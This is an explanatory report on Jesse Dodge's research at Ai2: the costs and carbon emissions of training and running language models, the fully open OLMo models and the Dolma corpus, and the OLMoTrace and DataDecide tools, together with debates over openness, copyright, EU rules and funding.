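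To see what researchers were aiming for, the team read 60 papers from three leading conferences. Better accuracy was the main claim in 90% of the papers from ACL, a language-processing conference, 80% of those from NeurIPS and 75% of those from CVPR, a computer vision conference. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a gain in efficiency. The NeurIPS figure was higher, at 55%, because many of its papers prove how quickly an algorithm learns, which the team counted as efficiency. The sample is small (about 20 papers per conference, if split evenly), but the gap between accuracy and efficiency at ACL is too wide to be due to chance.

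### What a result costs

Schwartz and Dodge's team summed up the cost of a research result $R$ in one line:

$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

$E$ is the computation needed to process one example, which rises with the size of the model. $D$ is the number of examples in the training dataset. $H$ is the number of hyperparameter trials. Because the terms multiply, doubling all three requires eight times as much computation.

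The paper gives an extreme example of each. One version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, needed 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs to play a single game (a high $E$). The language model XLNet trained on 32 billion word pieces, about ten times as many as BERT used the year before (a high $D$). Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks in one search for a better design (a high $H$). Returns diminish in each case. For example, ResNeXt, the successor to the image-recognition model ResNet, took almost 35% more computation and improved accuracy by 0.5%.

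The formula's inventors acknowledge that it is a simplification. It leaves out how many times the model goes through the dataset, and it treats every trial as taking the same amount of computation. *Show Your Work* had asked researchers to report the third term, which is still the one they most often leave out.

### Why count operations?

Requiring papers to report the resources they use means choosing a unit. The team wanted one that would give the same result across labs, years and hardware, which ruled out most of the obvious candidates. Climate-minded researchers want to reduce carbon emissions, but these depend on the local power grid and the time of day. Electricity use and running time both depend on the hardware, and running time also depends on what else the machine is doing. The number of parameters doesn't depend on hardware, but models use their parameters in different ways. AlexNet,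 an image classifier from 2012, has more parameters than ResNet but needs far less computation.

The paper "Green AI" proposes measuring computation in floating point operations (FPO), the number of basic arithmetic steps. A researcher can calculate this on paper by assigning a value to each addition and multiplication, then totaling the values for the larger operations built from them. For example, multiplying a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix by a vector takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions for each of 1,000 outputs, or about 2 million operations on any machine.

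FPO ignores memory use, which also takes energy and money. It also depends on how efficient the code is, since two implementations of the same model can do different amounts of work. For a climate argument, the larger drawback is that FPO doesn't depend on hardware, which is also its main advantage. A training run has the same FPO on an old chip powered by coal as on a new one powered by a dam, so FPO can show which method needs less computation but not how much carbon anyone emitted. In later work Dodge measured electricity and carbon directly. In their review of 103 studies, also titled *Green AI*, Rojahn and Grum (2025) widened the term to cover carbon, water and the manufacture of hardware.

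### The rebound objection

If training becomes more efficient, labs may train more. Economists call this a rebound effect, or Jevons' paradox when total resource use ends up higher than before. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, looked for this effect in 234 notable AI models. They found that the energy used for training rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025 even though chips became far more efficient, and that models trained on more efficient chips tended to use more energy in total. In their simulation, the carbon footprint of training still rose when electricity got 25% cleaner every year from 2019.

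This shows that efficiency has not been enough to reduce the total, but it's weaker evidence that efficiency caused the growth. Labs had other reasons to train larger models, and nobody knows what they would have done with worse chips. In places, Morand and his colleagues say only that the pattern is "consistent with" a rebound. They also cite a counterexample from 2012 to 2018, when demand for computing in data centers grew exponentially but their energy use rose by only about 5%. In Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog*, the computer scientist Andrew Chien says data center growth began to outpace efficiency gains around the end of 2020.

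Schwartz and Dodge's team called Green AI an option, not a mandate, and said that Red AI also makes valuable contributions. This made the proposal easier to accept, but it also leaves a lab free to adopt every efficient method and use the saved computation to train a bigger model. The climate case for Green AI is therefore weaker than the case that it helps researchers with small budgets, because a cheaper method helps a student whatever the large labs do with it. The case for disclosure is also unaffected. Morand and his colleagues had to estimate the training time of 103 of the 234 models they studied because the developers had not published enough to calculate it.

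### Where and when to train

Emissions depend on the grid as well as the amount of computing, so a researcher can reduce them without changing the model at all. Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, built a tool to measure this for computers rented from Microsoft's cloud service. The calculation is

$$\text{emissions} = \text{energy used} \times \text{local marginal carbon intensity}.$$

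Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour at a given place and time. Marginal carbon intensity covers only the power plants that respond to extra demand. If a grid gets most of its power from dams but turns up a gas plant when demand rises, its average intensity is low, but a new training job causes extra emissions from the gas plant. The team used marginal figures for every five minutes of 2020 in 16 cloud regions, and gave no credit for carbon offsets or purchases of renewable energy.

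Dodge and his colleagues measured the electricity used to train 11 models. The smallest took about 20 minutes on one GPU. The largest, a language model with 6.1 billion parameters, used 13,800 kWh in eight days on 256 GPUs, which completed about 13% of its training. A full run would have taken 60 days and, by the team's estimate, about 103,500 kWh. That would emit 20.7 tonnes of CO2 in the cleanest region, where electricity averages 200 grams of CO2 per kWh, and 78.1 tonnes in the dirtiest, where it averages 755 grams. The difference is about what seven average American homes emit in a year through their energy use, at 8.3 tonnes each.

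These are underestimates because the tool counted only the GPUs. In a separate test on one server, the GPU drew 74% of the power used by the processors and memory together, and cooling would add to that total.

The team also simulated two ways of choosing when to run a job. With a "flexible start", the job waits for the best time and then runs without stopping. With "pause and resume", it stops whenever the grid's carbon intensity is high. The savings below are averages across all 16 regions and the whole year. For the large model, they refer to the eight-day partial run.

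| Model and extra time allowed | Flexible start | Pause and resume |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 billion parameters, 24 hours | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 6.1 billion parameters, double the duration | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Small image model (25 minutes), 24 hours | 25.9% | 27.1% |
| Small image model, double the duration | 2.7% | 3.1% |

For the large model, a flexible start within 24 hours saves almost no emissions, while pausing and resuming the job over twice its normal duration saves 11.4%. Both the pausing and the extra week are needed, because pausing within 24 hours saves only 2.5% and a flexible start with the extra week saves only 2.6%. A short job can fit entirely into the cleanest part of the day, but a long one runs through several days and nights whenever it starts, so waiting a few hours makes little difference.

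Choosing a cleaner region cuts emissions much more than changing when a job runs. Moving from the dirtiest region to the cleanest cuts them by 74%, though moving from an average region would save less. The time-shifting results are somewhat optimistic for long jobs, because the simulation used the grid's actual future carbon intensity, while real forecasts reached only 24 hours ahead. Dodge and his co-authors note that a cleaner region may cost more and that moving the data there uses energy too.

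Moving a job from region to region while it runs, a strategy known as "follow-the-sun", combines the two. Vergallo, Cruz and colleagues (2025) simulated this for seven European cities with 2021 grid data in *On the Effectiveness of the 'Follow-the-Sun' Strategy in Mitigating the Carbon Footprint*. Starting the job at once and moving it when another city's grid was cleaner cut emissions by 5.9% on average, with no delay. Also letting the job wait for a cleaner time to start cut emissions by 14.6%, but the job finished 15.6 hours late on average. In the same test, a flexible start alone cut emissions by 5.7%, and pause and resume cut them by 6.5%.

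The result may not apply to large models. Vergallo's team used four small fraud-detection programs, the largest of which consumed 3.3 kWh, and ignored the time and energy it takes to stop and restart a job. They also assumed that a computer would always be free in the next city, which is reasonable for one GPU but not for 256.

### The footprint of OLMo

The cloud study did not count the trial runs that come before a final one, the $H$ in the 2019 formula. Ai2 was in a good position to do so because it was training the OLMo models. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, with Dodge as last author, added up the emissions of models with between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters:

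| Source | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 312 |
| Development | 159 |
| Manufacturing the hardware | 22 |
| Total | 493 |

Development here means failed runs, searches for good hyperparameters, tests of different data mixtures and similar experiments, 813 runs in all. It emitted about half as much as the final runs, or a third of the total. The team believed they were the first to publish such a figure for a large language model. (It also shows how rough the 2019 formula is. Most development runs are much smaller or shorter than a final run, so counting them as equal would make development look far more expensive than it was.)

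To get these numbers, the team recorded the GPUs' power draw several times a second. This was more accurate than assuming the chips always run at full power, as Meta had done for its Llama models. OLMo's GPUs drew over 85% of their maximum power during training but about 15% when the system stopped to save a copy of the model. The team then multiplied the energy by the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, and by the carbon intensity of the grid. For the main cluster, in Texas, the PUE was 1.2 and the carbon intensity was 332 grams per kWh.

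The 332-gram figure is an average reported by the local utility, whereas Dodge had argued in 2022 for using marginal intensity. The team followed the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for corporate reporting, which does not allow marginal figures. The emissions totals in the two studies are therefore not strictly comparable.

The manufacturing figure is the least certain, because Nvidia does not publish the emissions from making its chips and the team had to use an earlier estimate. The development figures also seem inconsistent. The 65 tonnes for the 7-billion-parameter models match the listed energy only without the PUE, while the 46 tonnes for the 13-billion-parameter model match only with it. The effect on the total is probably small, but the published totals are safer to use than sums of the rows.

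### Olmo 3 and the growth of development

A year later, development's share was much larger. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) put the footprint of the Olmo 3 models at 4,251 tonnes in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, a follow-up without Dodge. The final runs emitted 647 tonnes and development 2,757. Generating synthetic training data added 675, and manufacturing the hardware 172. Development took 82.2% of the GPU hours, not counting the data generation.

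The main reason is that training now has more stages. Olmo 3 went through pretraining, further training on selected data and on long documents, and several kinds of post-training, and the developers experimented at every stage. Post-training takes especially large amounts of energy for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Post-training the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the ordinary version. Most of that energy went into generating practice answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens. Even so, the reasoning model's post-training used only about 98,000 kWh, compared with 1.5 million kWh for the base model that both versions share.

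Morrison and his co-authors describe this as a rise from about 50% of total compute in the earlier study. But in that 2025 paper, development came to about 50% of the *final runs*, not of the total. It made up about 41% of all GPU hours and 34% of emissions from development and final runs together, against 81% for Olmo 3. The increase was therefore steeper than the follow-up paper claims. Morand and colleagues make a similar mistake when they cite the 2025 paper to say that development runs can account for at least half of the total footprint.

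The two totals are not directly comparable either. The follow-up multiplies GPU power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and other computing equipment, which the first study left out. Without that factor, the Olmo 3 total would be about 2,500 tonnes, or five times the earlier figure instead of nearly nine.

The 82% may not hold for other developers, since a nonprofit that publishes its research may experiment more than a company repeating a known recipe. But Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis of three major AI companies' financial disclosures, which found that final training runs made up only 10–23% of spending on research computing. This is independent evidence that the pattern is common.

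### A light bulb for 20 minutes

Training happens once, but people use a model billions of times, and outsiders have had much less information about the energy this use takes. In July 2024 Dodge told a reporter that one ChatGPT query uses about as much electricity as a light bulb does in 20 minutes. NPR's *AI brings soaring emissions for Google and Microsoft* (2024) called this "back-of-the-napkin math" and did not give the bulb's wattage. A 9-watt LED bulb would use 3 watt-hours (Wh) in that time, and a 60-watt incandescent bulb would use 20 Wh.

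The lower figure agrees with a well-known 2023 estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries, who also got about 3 Wh, based on assumptions about the model and the chips. The figures companies published in 2025 were much lower. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). In August, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. The energy for one query would light Dodge's LED bulb for about two minutes by Altman's figure and about a minute and a half by Google's.

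Dodge's figure of 3 Wh was about nine to twelve times too high for a typical text query in 2025, but it is less clear whether it was too high when Dodge gave it. Google's researchers also reported that the energy per median Gemini prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than twice Dodge's figure. Their claim is about Gemini rather than ChatGPT, but it makes 3 Wh hard to dismiss as absurd for its time.

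Estimates of the energy used per query also depend on what they include. Google's included idle backup machines, ordinary processors, memory and cooling. Counting only what most earlier studies did, mainly the active AI chips, would have given 0.10 Wh. How a company runs its model matters even more. In a test by Morrison and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model used about 20 times as much GPU energy per answer when requests arrived once a second as when they all arrived together and the chip could process many at once.

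The Google figure leaves out training, users' devices and the internet connection between them and Google. It covers only text, not images or video. It is also a median, so it reveals little about long requests, such as those where a model works through a task for an hour, which may account for much of the total. It is unclear what Altman's figure includes, because he didn't explain how OpenAI had arrived at it or what it meant by an average query. Neither figure gives a total without the number of queries. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) pointed out that the efficiency gains came while overall AI use was rapidly expanding.

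Dodge's remark gave a single number without a method, a fault he criticizes in other people's papers. He was speaking to a reporter, though, and had no good data to use. OpenAI did not disclose its emissions in 2024, and in August 2025 CBS News reported that no regulation required companies to disclose how much energy their AI tools used. Google's paper is the more useful of the two disclosures because it explains what the company counted, so others can dispute its choices. But the measurements come from Google's internal systems, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

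## OLMo and the case for open training data

Ai2 published nearly everything about the OLMo models, including their energy use. The first release, in February 2024, included four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and one 1-billion-parameter model. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) list what Ai2 released with the models: the training corpus, the training and evaluation code, the measurements logged during training, and more than 500 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Outsiders can also determine which text the model was trained on at each step. A researcher who wants to know when the model learned a fact can test successive checkpoints and look up the text it was trained on between them.

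The paper accompanying the release has no detailed records of runs that diverged or failed to learn, which is relevant to Dodge's earliest complaint. The team attributed the omission to the page limit.

Dodge is listed 39th of 43 authors, and senior researchers usually appear near the end. His contribution is clearer in three of the project's tools, on which he was last author: Catwalk, the software that ran the tests; Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from 585 domains; and "What's In My Big Data?", which Ai2 included for analyzing the corpus. On his *about me* page, Dodge also mentions helping to create the corpus and bringing ethical principles into the project.

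The 7-billion-parameter OLMo averaged 69.3% on eight tests of common sense and basic science. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 of the same size averaged 70.5%, so a fully open model could perform almost as well at that scale.

### How Ai2 built Dolma

Ai2 named the corpus Dolma. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), with Dodge second to last of 36 authors, describe its contents in *Dolma*:

| Source | Tokens (billions) |
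|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 2,479 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 411 |
| Reddit posts and comments | 89 |
| Scientific papers from Semantic Scholar | 70 |
| Out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg | 6 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4 |
| Total | 3,059 |

The team wanted a corpus like the ones commercial developers use, but those developers rarely describe theirs. When no known method settled a question, the team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens prepared one way, trained another on tokens prepared differently, and compared the scores. These experiments led them, for example, to treat each Reddit comment as a separate document instead of joining whole threads.

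The web pages came from 25 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2020 and 2023. The team first used software to drop pages rated less than 50% likely to be English (C4 required 99%) and to delete paragraphs that recur across many pages, such as menus. This cut the data from 175 terabytes to 28. The team then removed duplicates, low-quality text, toxic text and some personal information. They kept only one of C4's quality rules, the one that removes text without closing punctuation, which worked better alone than the full set did.

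Dolma's toxicity filter removes individual sentences, whereas C4's blocklist deleted a whole page for a single listed word. The team trained two classifiers on a public collection of toxic comments, one for hate and one for sexual content, and deleted any sentence that scored above 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale. A medical page that uses a listed word can therefore stay in the dataset intact or lose only one sentence.

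That cutoff removed 5.5–7.3% of the text. A far stricter cutoff of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9% and generally produced better models, but it would have left the team short of their target of two to three trillion tokens. The team disclosed that they chose the laxer cutoff for this reason. They also released their filtering software, so anyone who disagrees with the choice can rerun it with a different cutoff.

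Scoring sentences fixes the crudest fault of a word list, but it may not fix the bias against dialects. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods of detecting toxicity have discriminated against minority groups. Dolma also includes a copy of C4 that was filtered further, so the text C4's blocklist removed is still missing from that part. For Reddit, the team used a blocklist of 26,123 banned or adult forums rather than a list of words.

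### OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and after

Ai2 released the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in March 2025. In its December newsletter, Ai2 (2025) called it the first fully open model to beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Olmo 3 followed in November with 7 and 32 billion parameters, including "thinking" (reasoning) versions. Its corpus, Dolma 3, has 5.9 trillion tokens.

*Olmo 3 (2025)* compares the larger Olmo 3 thinking model with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, one of the best open-weight models of that size. Olmo 3 had narrowed the gap but not closed it, while training on about a sixth as many tokens. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the models' post-training, was blunter when he left in 2026. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he described Olmo as obviously far from the frontier, even among models of its own size.

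Ai2 announced no new flagship Olmo model from August to November 2026, but it did announce Olmo-core 3, software for training mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. On December 1, Ai2 published *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, about a fully open research agent with 4 billion parameters. By then, open-weight developers were building much larger models. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, 75 times as many as the largest Olmo 3 model.

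### OLMoTrace

Users can look up where a model's words may have come from when the whole corpus is available. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this. The tool compares each answer from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training text, in 3.2 billion documents. Dodge is the paper's last author, and the paper lists his contribution as advising.

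Reading all of that for every answer would take far too long, so the team sorted it in advance. They listed every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, which puts passages that begin with the same words side by side. To find the longest match for a stretch of the answer, the software finds where that stretch would fall in the list and checks the entries just before and after it. One of those two shares the longest possible opening with the stretch. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so a lookup takes about 40 steps.

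The tool processes an answer as follows:

1. From each token in the answer, it finds the longest run of text that appears word for word in the training data. A run cannot continue past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and the tool drops runs that lie inside longer ones.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs. For each run, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data, so long runs and rare words produce low numbers. It keeps the lowest, one run for every 20 tokens of the answer.
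3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and also excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula, by how well their words match the question and answer together. Brighter colors mark the more relevant ones.

For an average answer of 458 tokens, the tool keeps 23 runs and takes about four and a half seconds.

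In one published example, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and the tool highlighted the phrase. All ten words occur in that order in the training data, so the first step finds the whole phrase and drops fragments such as "was built for the". "Needle" and "1962" are fairly rare, which helps the phrase pass the second step. The tool then shows ten documents, the maximum, so there may be more matches. The user can open one, read the text around the match and usually find the original web page's address, but still has to judge whether that page is reliable.

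The match does not prove that any of those documents caused OLMo to write the sentence. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes, or even as supporting evidence. Many other pages presumably give the same date in different words, so the model would probably still answer 1962 if Ai2 retrained it without the ten documents. Such retraining would directly test whether the documents affected the answer. Researchers can approximate it with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an answer, but these require too much computation to run on trillions of tokens. Ai2's newsletter nevertheless said that the tool traces outputs "back to their source", which is more than the paper supports.

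Some matches are simply off topic. In 98 test conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the top-ranked document relevant 63% of the time.

OLMoTrace can also miss a real source, because it needs the exact words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets (2026)* reports a test on computer code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below another method at ranking the true source highly. *One Model, Many Morals (2025)* applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which may partly explain the difference.

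Changing the training data gives better evidence of what causes a model's behavior. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, an outside company, had used Ai2's post-training data to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples and then tested targeted fixes.

### DataDecide

Developers often choose a corpus by training small models on several candidates and using the one that performs best for the large model. They rarely find out whether this worked, because nobody pays to train the large model on the rejected corpora as well. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), again with Dodge as last author, made this comparison in *DataDecide*, training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, including C4 and several versions of Dolma. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models, though they stopped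 most of the repeat runs early.

The 25 corpora make 300 pairs. For each pair, the team checked whether the corpus that did better with a small model also did better with the 1-billion-parameter one. With small models of 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80% of the pairs, or roughly 240, compared with the 150 expected from guessing. The computing needed for training rises with parameters times tokens, and every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so it rises with the square of the model's size. A model with 150 million parameters therefore needs only about 2% of the computing that the 1-billion-parameter model does.

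The team also tried eight ways of extrapolating a trend from several small sizes, but none gave more accurate choices for the same amount of computing. They got better results by scoring the small models on how much probability they gave the correct answer, instead of whether they chose it. Some benchmarks then became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the large model's computing, though two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to chance.

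A model with 1 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and the team saw the corpora's trend lines cross often, so the best corpus at that size could do worse than another at 32 billion. The experiment still shows why researchers need open data. The team could not have isolated the effect of the data by downloading finished models, because existing models also differ in design and training. The work took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the team released all the models, including those trained on the weaker corpora, so that others can test new prediction methods without repeating the training.

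### The argument for openness

Dodge has made much of the case for openness in papers with many co-authors, so his own views are hard to separate from theirs. The shortest version is in the OLMo paper's ethics statement, where Groeneveld and colleagues write that openness is essential for understanding what models can and cannot do, and for letting more people help develop them. They add that building on a released model saves resources and reduces emissions, because people don't have to train their own.

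Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) makes a similar case on the institute's behalf, using examples from outside researchers. One group used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased benchmark questions in a training corpus can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Dodge's 2021 audit would have missed such questions. Another group studied demographic bias in medical uses. Ai2 has an interest in the conclusion, but the first example is hard to dispute because nobody can search for paraphrased questions in a corpus they can't read.

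### Copyright, privacy and misuse

Open training data still contains other people's writing. Soldaini and colleagues left Books3, a collection of books at the center of several lawsuits, out of Dolma and took code only from projects with permissive licenses. They conceded that Dolma's web pages might include copyrighted text, that no tool could reliably find it in so large a corpus, and that the law was unsettled. They considered using only text whose owners had consented, but decided against it because no leading model was trained that way and they wanted Dolma to resemble the data behind real models.

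The scientific reason for publishing a training corpus is good, but it does not address the objection of owners who never agreed to the use of their pages. Openness does let owners find their pages and ask Ai2 to remove them, which they cannot do with a secret corpus. Removal comes too late, though, for copies already downloaded and models already trained on the text. Publishing a corpus also makes a developer easier to sue than a rival that used the same pages and did not disclose them.

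The Dolma team searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They masked these in documents containing five or fewer and deleted documents containing more. Software that recognizes other personal details was too slow for a corpus of this size, so names and home addresses can remain. Although the pages were already public, a searchable corpus makes them easier to find, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could expose personal information. The Dolma team say they will give up reproducibility where the harm to people is significant, which seems the right priority.

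Groeneveld and colleagues accept that people may misuse the models, but argue that a stricter license for OLMo would not have removed the risk because comparable models were already available under permissive terms. This is convincing for OLMo, which has never been the most capable model anyone could download, but it would not justify releasing a model more dangerous than any before it. The concern about misuse also applies mostly to releasing a model's parameters, since a corpus alone is of little use to a criminal who cannot afford to train on it.

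### Commercial secrecy and the EU's rules

Companies have a reason to keep a good corpus secret, since it took them work to build and a competitor could copy it. Showing that disclosure helps science does not give them a reason to disclose. Stanford HAI, a research institute that also wants fully open models, leaves room for a compromise in which a developer publishes a thorough account of the data that outsiders can audit, instead of the data itself. That would protect part of the secret, but researchers could not run an experiment like DataDecide with only the account.

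The EU's AI Act requires less disclosure. Developers, including those of open models, must summarize their training data, and the official template asks for the largest web domains behind any scraped text. Small companies may list only the top 1,000, and in C4 the top 1,000 domains supplied just 8% of the tokens. Developers must also document or estimate the energy a model used, but they need only give this to regulators on request. The Act exempts open-source models from the energy requirement unless they pose a systemic risk. It does not require anyone to release a corpus, checkpoints or trial runs.

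### Who pays for open models

In March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. The board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale, and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." The board had to consider whether donations were best spent trying to keep up with companies that spend billions. Ai2's main funder had also switched from providing an overall annual budget to funding individual proposals.

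GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including Farhadi and the core of the OLMo team. Among them were Dirk Groeneveld, first author on the OLMo paper, and Luca Soldaini, first author on the Dolma paper. Dodge, by then at Meta, was not among those GeekWire named.

Ai2 replied that it had seen "a small number of departures" and that its mission was unchanged. The ten people who left were a small share of a staff of about 200, but they knew best how to build Olmo. Ai2 also pointed to a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million project led by Noah Smith, Dodge's doctoral adviser, and funded by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. The interim chief executive, Peter Clark, promised longer-term research and said that Ai2 would keep working in the open.

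Hilf's point about cost is a strong objection to building open models at the frontier, but a weaker one to open data, because much of the research that needs open data can use small models, as DataDecide did. A harder problem may be that the data now in demand was never public. In *There is no posttraining data commons*, Hall (2026) points out that pretraining could draw on decades of text people had put online for other reasons. Post-training needs tasks for a model to practice on, and there is no comparable public stock of these. Lambert wrote on leaving Ai2 that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further back.
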